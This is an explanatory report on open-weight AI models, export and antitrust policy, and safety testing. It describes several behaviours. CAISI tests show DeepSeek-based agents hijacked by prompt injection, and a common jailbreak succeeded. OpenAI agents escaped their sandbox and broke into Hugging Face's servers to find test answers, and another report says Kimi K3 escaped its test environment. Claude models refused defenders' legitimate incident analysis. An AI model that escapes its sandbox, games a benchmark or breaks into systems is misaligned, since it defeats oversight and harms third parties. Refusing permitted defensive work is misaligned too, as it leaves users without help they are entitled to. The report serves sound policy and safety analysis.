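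But DeepSeek also published real inventions. One was a form of attention (the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones) that used only 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual design. Other followers could use such inventions to overtake DeepSeek, and several Chinese developers now have better models than V4.1 Flash. So the explanation shows why DeepSeek need not fear OpenAI, but not why it helps Moonshot and Z.ai.

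Some people also suspect that the Chinese state encouraged DeepSeek. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's work through R1, and the clearest evidence of state money came more than a year later. Sinocism (2026) translates an account of DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). A national AI investment fund put in 1 billion yuan, at most 2% of the total, while Liang put in 20 billion and the internet company Tencent 10 billion. Liang told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed.

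Encouragement doesn't have to be financial, though. ChinaTalk interprets the investor meeting as a sign that Liang has partly accepted the role of national champion and buys Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese supply of hardware. This shows that DeepSeek's aims and the government's overlap, but it is weak evidence that the government asked for open weights.

### Whether DeepSeek can keep publishing

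In the 2024 interview Liang promised that DeepSeek would not become a closed company. He has kept the promise so far. As of August 2026, DeepSeek had released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence. Keeping it may become harder, because draft rules that China's commerce ministry published in October 2026 would, according to ChinaTalk, require licences to export some frontier models. Liang also said in the interview that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, but in May 2026 it completed the round with outside investors, at a pre-money valuation of about $54 billion.

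Outside investors usually expect a return, and Liang discussed a future public sale of shares with them. But he supplied 40% of the money himself, which should make it harder for the others to force a change of policy. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek then suspended a second funding round in July, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition with the United States spread online. The remarks came from leaked records of the investor meeting. The Low Down (2026), which published parts of the records, describes them only as a purported transcript.

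Chips may limit DeepSeek more than money does, as Liang said in 2024, when American export controls already barred Nvidia from selling China its best processors. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the controls covered that chip. Huawei has since allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger Chinese internet companies. In the leaked records, Liang says DeepSeek can also obtain some "noncompliant chips". This supply is unreliable for training each new generation of models.

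### What users outside China gained and what they took on

R1 made reasoning models much cheaper to use. At launch DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. Other hosts could offer R1 too, so customers did not have to rely on DeepSeek to keep the price low.

The price advantage shrank as American companies released cheaper models. By September 2025 CAISI found that one of the American models it tested cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results.

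R1 also made a model roughly as capable as o1 available to people in countries that OpenAI did not serve. Because its weights were public, people could keep using it even if they lost access to DeepSeek's own service. At the end of January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but an Italian company could still run R1 on its own servers or rent it from another host.

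People who could not afford a large server could use smaller, weaker models instead. DeepSeek made six of these by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from R1's training. The smallest run on a personal computer but are much less capable than R1.

Users also got a model that reflected Chinese censorship. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Perplexity used the open weights to retrain R1 on the censored subjects, but the original model still gives DeepSeek's version of them, even when a user runs it on a private server in another country.

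CAISI's security tests matter more for businesses that want a model to act for them. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser or an email account, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in a web page or message it reads. CAISI tested agents built on R1-0528, an updated R1 that it considered DeepSeek's most secure model. On average, they were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

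CAISI is not neutral on Chinese AI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) notes that the report calls Chinese models "adversary AI". Some of CAISI's tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. The tested models also date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the V4 line.

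DeepSeek, however, partly agrees with CAISI about jailbreaks. In its paper, the company says that a jailbroken R1 can produce dangerous instructions, and rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of GPT-4o from May 2024. It reports much better safety results when R1 runs behind the filters of DeepSeek's official service, but those filters do not come with the weights.

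## gpt-oss and other open releases by closed labs

The companies whose restrictions users want to escape could publish models themselves. OpenAI considered doing so in October 2022, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Altman expected the release to discourage others from publishing similarly capable models and to make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Those aims gave OpenAI a reason to publish a model good enough to undercut small rivals, but not to publish its best model.

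### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI did not release the model that Altman described. In January 2025, after DeepSeek published R1, he admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the policy was not OpenAI's highest priority, according to Fortune (2025). On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). He then postponed it twice, saying in June that the researchers had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for, and in July that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back after publishing them.

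OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, while the smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. OpenAI compressed most of the weights to about four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, as much as many laptops have. According to OpenAI's model card, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At the $2 an hour that the Olmo team assumed, the training would have cost about $4.2 million, far less than a frontier run.

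The table compares the larger gpt-oss model with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, two closed models OpenAI released in April 2025. All the scores are OpenAI's own. *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, by Ruiz and Patel, lists the first three for gpt-oss.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
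| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, with tools) | 97.9 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 57.6 | 50.1 | 59.8 |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) claimed near-parity with o4-mini on reasoning tests, and these scores support that. It also claimed that gpt-oss beat o4-mini in competition mathematics, which the AIME scores do not support. Still, gpt-oss beat the original R1's 71.5 on GPQA Diamond with about a sixth as many parameters. OpenAI released gpt-oss less than four months after o4-mini, but only two days before GPT-5, which it kept closed.

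Gpt-oss lifted the same restrictions as any open-weight model with a permissive license. For example, users can distill it, and OpenAI can't retire it. It also shows its full reasoning, which o1 did not. But it still refuses many requests, and it handles only text. In the announcement, OpenAI advises developers who want images or built-in tools to use its paid service, so it could release gpt-oss for free and still sell a better product.

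OpenAI has not followed gpt-oss with a stronger general open-weight model. In October 2025 it published versions of gpt-oss for classifying harmful content. It launched several closed models between 9 July and 4 November 2026, but its list of releases for that period contains no open-weight model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the leading American open-weight model until Muse Spark Open came out, so by October 2026 gpt-oss could have ranked no higher than Nemotron, which was far behind the best Chinese models.

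### Gemma, Grok and the retired models

Google has published open-weight models more regularly than OpenAI. It sells access to its Gemini models and has released a separate family of small models, Gemma, since February 2024. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead of its own licence, which had included rules on use. The largest Gemma 4 model has only 31 billion parameters. It suits private use on one good processor and probably draws few customers away from Gemini, but it cannot replace a frontier model.

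Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence in March 2024. In February 2025 Musk said the company would generally open each version once the next was fully out. Six months later, when it was already selling Grok 4, xAI published Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, under a licence that forbids using it to train other models.

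Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, or around February 2026. In July 2026, City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) said xAI had moved away from open weights early on, which suggests that it had not released Grok 3 by then. Publishing an old model saves the cost of training a new one for release, and Meta did much the same with Muse Spark Open. But users can't plan around these releases if the lab doesn't keep to its dates.

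Some of the people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o asked the company to publish the model's weights. Others have asked for the weights of o4-mini and text-davinci-003, a model from 2022. OpenAI has published none of these and appears not to have answered the requests publicly. Anthropic has promised to preserve its old models but has not promised to release them.

Dangerous capabilities are unlikely to be OpenAI's main reason for withholding GPT-4o, because gpt-oss reasons better and OpenAI judged it safe to publish. Lawsuits are a more specific concern. Families have sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o encouraged relatives who were suicidal, and OpenAI could not correct copies of the model after publishing it. Releasing the weights would also reveal GPT-4o's size and design, which OpenAI has kept secret, whereas it designed gpt-oss for release.

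### Retraining gpt-oss as an attacker would

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that after a release, the developer can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. A developer therefore has to judge beforehand what other people could turn the model into. Measuring how often the published version refuses harmful requests isn't a way to judge this, since downloaders can remove the refusals. DeepSeek had tested R1 without the filters of its own service, but OpenAI went further and tested a version of its model that it had retrained to be as harmful as possible.

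*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which OpenAI's staff carried out before the release. They imagined an attacker with technical experts, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its performance on general tests stayed about the same. They then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

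The team compared the results with those of o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It took its threshold from OpenAI's scale of dangerous capabilities, on which a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well on average as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology. However, at least one Chinese model scored about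 as well on most of the tests as gpt-oss did before the retraining.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Gpt-oss still scored below o3 on problems from hacking competitions, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with hacking, such as running out of time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too early.

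These results suggest that gpt-oss added little to what a skilled attacker could already do with other models in August 2025. OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models, so their worst-case versions may be more capable than the study shows, which would make the added risk of gpt-oss even smaller. However, the team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a future attacker can apply better methods to the same weights. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in an attack, so a score cannot show whether somebody could carry out a real one. OpenAI wanted to release the model and judged the results itself, although three outside groups reviewed its method.

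Wallace and colleagues add that comparing a new model with existing ones can mislead. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable while the total danger grows. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

OpenAI already has closed models with abilities that would keep an open-weight model from meeting the standard that gpt-oss met. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT Agent, a version that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, and in 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at the higher Critical level in cybersecurity. To publish the weights of such a model on the same terms as gpt-oss, OpenAI would have to remove the dangerous ability in a way that downloaders could not easily reverse.

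### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

A model may be harder to misuse if it never learns hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, a hundredth of what the largest K2 Horizon model needed.

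One model was trained on the full text collection. For the most strictly filtered model, a program removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8% to 9% of the documents, including much ordinary science. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

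The filtered models scored much lower on questions about biological threats, and no better than chance in one of the two question formats, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards added after the main training.

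That resistance is large compared with earlier methods but small in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, and a longer attack would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble getting good data. The dataset used in these attacks and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and the dataset contains only fairly harmless material.

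Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant passage. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. However, someone who already has the right passage may not need the model much. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to frontier models, because the team used multiple-choice questions to test small models that had not been trained as chatbots.

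OpenAI's filtering seems to have achieved less. For gpt-oss, it reused a filter against hazardous text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not made this cut for o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, then compared them. Gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability. Half a dataset is probably enough for a model to learn most of the same facts, so a developer that wants O'Brien's result may have to remove nearly everything on the subject.

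O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but works badly for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. If they are right, the method should suit biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general assistant. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code as writing or repairing the program, and a model without that understanding would be useless to programmers. The failures in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests also suggest that hacking depends heavily on general skill at long tasks, which developers try to improve for ordinary customers.

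*How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, proposes that the United States build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. On this evidence, a developer could partly do this in biology, but would struggle to do it in cybersecurity without making the model worse at programming.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

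In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a way to get regular open releases from closed labs. The proposal, which the institute's *New Policy Memo* attributes to Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would offer the labs legal protection they already want.

The Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Labs fear that regulators could object even to cooperation on safety, such as an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models already public, possibly because of this fear, according to the legal publication Lawfare. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

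The labs have also asked Congress for a safe harbour that would shield them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that any lab using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have tested the models' risks.

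The memo argues for a schedule because businesses can't plan around releases that American companies may never repeat. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. The memo also denies that open weights make a model insecure. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

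A binding schedule would deal with the main weakness of gpt-oss as an alternative, which is that OpenAI alone decides whether to release a successor. But the labs have several reasons to resist one. According to the memo, they keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. A rival that holds the weights can generate unlimited training examples, and the lab can't stop it by closing its account. This is a reasonable concern for a recent model but a weak one for a model as old as GPT-4o, since rivals can now learn from much better models.

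Money is another reason, though the labs seldom give it. Amodei denies that Anthropic wants to protect its business. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Some of Anthropic's oldest models would presumably qualify, yet the company has kept them closed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the labs' safety concerns are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors.

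OpenAI's position is mixed. It signed an industry letter supporting open weights in July 2026. That same month, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

The memo concedes that few models would suit its plan. A release must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and not too revealing of the lab's methods. Timing makes this harder. The memo cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. To compete, an American lab would have to publish a model about that old, probably while still selling it or a close relative. A lab that found this too expensive could do without the safe harbour.

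The plan would also need someone to run the independent tests. In August 2026 the White House told companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that the law require large labs to publish small "analog" models, trained in a similar way to their largest closed models and distilled from them. Outside researchers could then use the small models to study how the closed ones work and to test safety methods. Because the small models would be less capable, labs would lose few customers to them, but a user shut out of Claude or GPT-6 would also gain little from them.

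## The Hugging Face break-in, when closed models refused the defenders

About a year after gpt-oss failed OpenAI's tests of simulated network attacks, the company's closed models broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters switched off (OpenAI, 2026). The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get from their isolated test environment onto the internet, then broke into the servers to find the answers to the test. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

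### How Hugging Face investigated

An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts detected the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Finding out what the attacker had done was harder, because the log held more than 17,000 actions, most of which had led nowhere. Hugging Face wanted its own AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

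Hugging Face first sent this work to closed frontier models through their developers' paid services. It did not initially name the models, but its longer report of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reports. To analyse the log, the agents had to submit the working attack commands and exploit code that filled it. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers. He added that the closed models were slower and more expensive, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

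Moving from Fable to Opus was unlikely to solve the problem. At launch, Fable 5 already sent blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and Opus has its own cyber filters.

Even occasional blocks can ruin this kind of analysis, because an agent makes many requests in a row. If an investigation takes 50 requests and the filter independently has a 5% chance of blocking each one, the chance that all 50 go through is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Somebody can reword and resend the blocked requests, but that uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

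Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face names Z.ai's own release, not one of the versions that others have modified to refuse less. Any refusals Z.ai had trained into the model evidently did not prevent the work, and there was no outside filter. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran privately, the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

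The time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate, which compares AI analysis with the usual methods, not GLM-5.2 with Claude. Mint's headline credits GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with stopping the attack. Jernite said GLM-5.2 had helped contain it quickly, but the written disclosure credits the model only with the forensic analysis. Staff fixed the vulnerability in the company's software, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

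### Do filters cost defenders more than attackers?

Hugging Face called its experience "the asymmetry problem" because no usage policy had restrained the attacker, while filters had blocked the people investigating the attack. The general argument is that a closed developer's filters restrict only people who use its models. Attackers can use other models, while defenders tend to stay with approved suppliers and follow their rules, so the filters may hurt defenders more. An open-weight model would remove that disadvantage, a point that more than 70 companies also made in a joint letter that July.

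Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Still, the advice suits the company, whose business is sharing open models.

The claim that attackers escape the filters was true in July because OpenAI had turned off the restrictions on its own models for a test. Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. Forrester, a research firm, criticised the combination of reduced safeguards for the attacking side and strict ones for the defending side. But a criminal can't ask OpenAI to turn off its filters, so the incident is weak evidence of how well filters restrain ordinary attackers.

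Anthropic's tests suggest that closed models' filters restrain some attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was testing its own product, but the difference is large. Attackers therefore face Claude's filters unless they have an equally good model without filters. Better open-weight models give more attackers that option, which weakens the case for filtering closed models and increases defenders' need for open ones.

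The filters also blocked defenders by mistake in July, and a developer can make such mistakes less common. Part of the problem was the wide margin that Anthropic had built into Fable 5's filters. Narrower filters would have let more of Hugging Face's work through. Other defenders had met the same problem with Opus. AppSec Santa (2026), a security blog, describes asking Claude which files a worm searched and where it sent the stolen data. Claude refused to discuss the worm, even though it targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

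However, a filter that reads only the request cannot avoid all such mistakes. An attacker could paste in a log of failed commands, claim to be investigating a break-in and ask which ones came closest to working. A real investigator might send the same text. To treat them differently, a developer has to know who is asking, which is the reason for vetting users.

It is also hard to compare how much filters hinder defenders and attackers. Hugging Face noticed when the filters blocked its work and told the public, but when an attacker gives up after several refusals, there is no victim to report it. One well-documented refusal shows that filters can hurt defenders at a bad moment, but not that they hinder defenders more than attackers overall.

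### How far one success with GLM-5.2 goes

Reading and sorting a long log is demanding, but easier than some other work defenders do, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software. Finding such a flaw takes the level of skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Hugging Face did not need that much skill, and its experience does not show that GLM-5.2 had it.

Open-weight models soon improved at the harder tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, released about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, could also build complete exploits without human help. They accept that this can help defenders as well as attackers. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models, so a defender using GLM-5.3 could still face an attacker with a better tool, as Hugging Face did. Developers also make a model less useful to defenders when they reduce its offensive skills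 before release, as Tencent and Moonshot have done.

An investigator's model must also resist manipulation, because it reads text written by an attacker. The attacker could hide a line in a log instructing the model to ignore certain events. In CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were much easier to hijack in this way than agents built on American models. GLM-5.2 may be much better, and Hugging Face reported no such problem, but a team that picks a model during an attack has little time to check. Forrester notes that Hugging Face's staff had to make decisions about the model's origin and supply chain during the incident.

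Few organisations are as well prepared to run a large model as Hugging Face, which has the processors and staff who work with open models every day. A reader commenting on the company's disclosure asked what smaller businesses should do, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop machines. Even if that is right, a hospital would have to buy and set up the machines before it needed them. Renting GLM-5.2 from a hosting company is easier, but the hospital would have to send the log to that company, which may add filters.

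### Vetted access before and after July

Developers of closed models offer defenders another way around the filters. A security team proves its identity and explains its work, and the developer relaxes the restrictions for that team. OpenAI and Anthropic had such programmes before the break-in.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further levels of verification in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it also gave approved defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer requests and could help them reverse-engineer malicious programs, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. A closed model suited to much of Hugging Face's work was therefore available three months before the attack,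 but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after it.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was less suitable. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* in July, the programme was free but did not cover Fable or customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex service. Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days and warned that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked.

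Two business days is a long wait during an attack, though quick for a routine application. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, it might have waited until Wednesday for permission to start work that GLM-5.2 finished in hours. Vetted access could have solved the problem only if the company had joined in advance, which is reasonable to ask of a large company and takes less effort than setting up a private model. But the programme required Anthropic to retain customers' data, so even with approval, Hugging Face would have had to send its attack log, including credentials, to another company's servers.

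Both developers expanded their programmes after July. On 10 August OpenAI added two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, its strongest model for security work, and said it would build the model into other companies' security products. It also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a model is most dangerous when users can instruct it directly, and much less so when they receive only a finished result, such as a suggested repair. A code scanner would not have analysed Hugging Face's log, but another company's tool for investigating break-ins, with Mythos 5 built in,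 might have.

Anthropic made the larger change on 6 October, when it divided its verification programme into three tiers and extended it to Mythos models. In May the blogger jcmunera had complained that the company did not publish its criteria for approval. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets them out in detail.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
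| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

Hugging Face's investigation would fall under Defense Access. Applicants need a paid plan and must prove their identity. Organisations must also meet security requirements, such as replacing their access keys at least every seven days. Individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. A security firm needs separate approval to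 use the programme for its clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

OpenAI describes its conditions more generally. It considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and approval "is not automatic". Individuals must be at least 18, and participants may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They can't share their access with outside customers, although approved security companies can build OpenAI's models into their products through a separate partner programme. Critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply for subsidised access, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* doesn't guarantee acceptance or a timeline.

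Under these programmes, the developers decide which defenders get the best tools, which is why Axios calls the companies cybersecurity's "kingmakers". Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Defenders in China can't buy commercial access to Claude. Approval also doesn't protect defenders from a government order, and the one in June cut off even the partners Anthropic had vetted.

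Data privacy is another reason to run an open-weight model, but a weaker one than it was in July. Anthropic still requires most members of its programme to let it keep their data, but it exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. For a hospital with no processors of its own, joining Defense Access before an attack is probably more practical than preparing to run GLM-5.2. A company that already runs its own models can do both, which would give it a substitute if a filter still blocked its work.

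## Kimi K3 and the dispute over banning open weights

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Within days, American officials were again discussing how to keep US companies from using Chinese open-weight models of the kind Hugging Face had just used in its investigation.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model has 896 experts in each of its specialised layers and uses 16 of them for each token, along with two that process every token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Moonshot opened its paid service first and promised the weights by 27 July. The weights were public by early August. At four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, so most users have to rent K3 from a hosting company. The licence lets people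 download and modify the model, but larger hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

### How close K3 came to the best closed models

In Moonshot's own tests, K3 came behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of every other model in the comparison, according to The Decoder. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* lists several tests that K3 won, including one by a fifth of a point. Independent testers found K3 ahead in one area and far behind in another.

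| Test | Who ran it | Kimi K3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench (programming) | Moonshot | 77.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol 77.6, Fable 5 76.8 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | Arena | 1,678 | Fable 5 1,634 |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | UK and US governments | 32% | GLM-5.2 24% |
| The Last Ones (average step reached in a 32-step network attack) | UK and US governments | 17 | Best US models 28.5, GLM-5.2 11 |

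Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports the Arena ratings, which come from users' votes. Under the usual formula for such ratings, K3's 44-point lead means it should win about 56% of its contests with Fable 5 (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−44/400))), a small advantage in one kind of programming.

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking skills together and published the results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 completed a full simulated attack on a network without defenders once in ten attempts. The two most reliable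 closed models completed it six and seven times.

The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards, so these figures compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. It is therefore less skilled at attacks than an unfiltered Claude or GPT model, but does far less to stop attackers than the filtered versions do.

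The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible because a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking if Claude's filters had blocked answers on that subject. But the test results alone can't show how Moonshot trained K3.

In August, reports that K3 had escaped from a test environment mentioned the UK institute, but an American company, Frontier Security, had run the test independently, using the institute's free software for isolating models, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The institute said Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims and that the problems came from how the company had configured the software. Frontier said that K3, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in earlier incidents, had not tried to break into other companies' websites. Even if Frontier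 is right, the escape would be weak evidence that K3 is unusually dangerous.

### From the first reports to the letter

American officials had considered restrictions well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025. The Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations, and separately drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered letting US companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Two security agencies considered a public warning. Officials who wanted light regulation stopped all four plans, but some of those officials had since left.

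In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, issued a memo on foreign companies' exploitation of American models, singling out China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). On 20 July, four days after K3's launch, Axios reported that support for a ban was growing again inside the administration.

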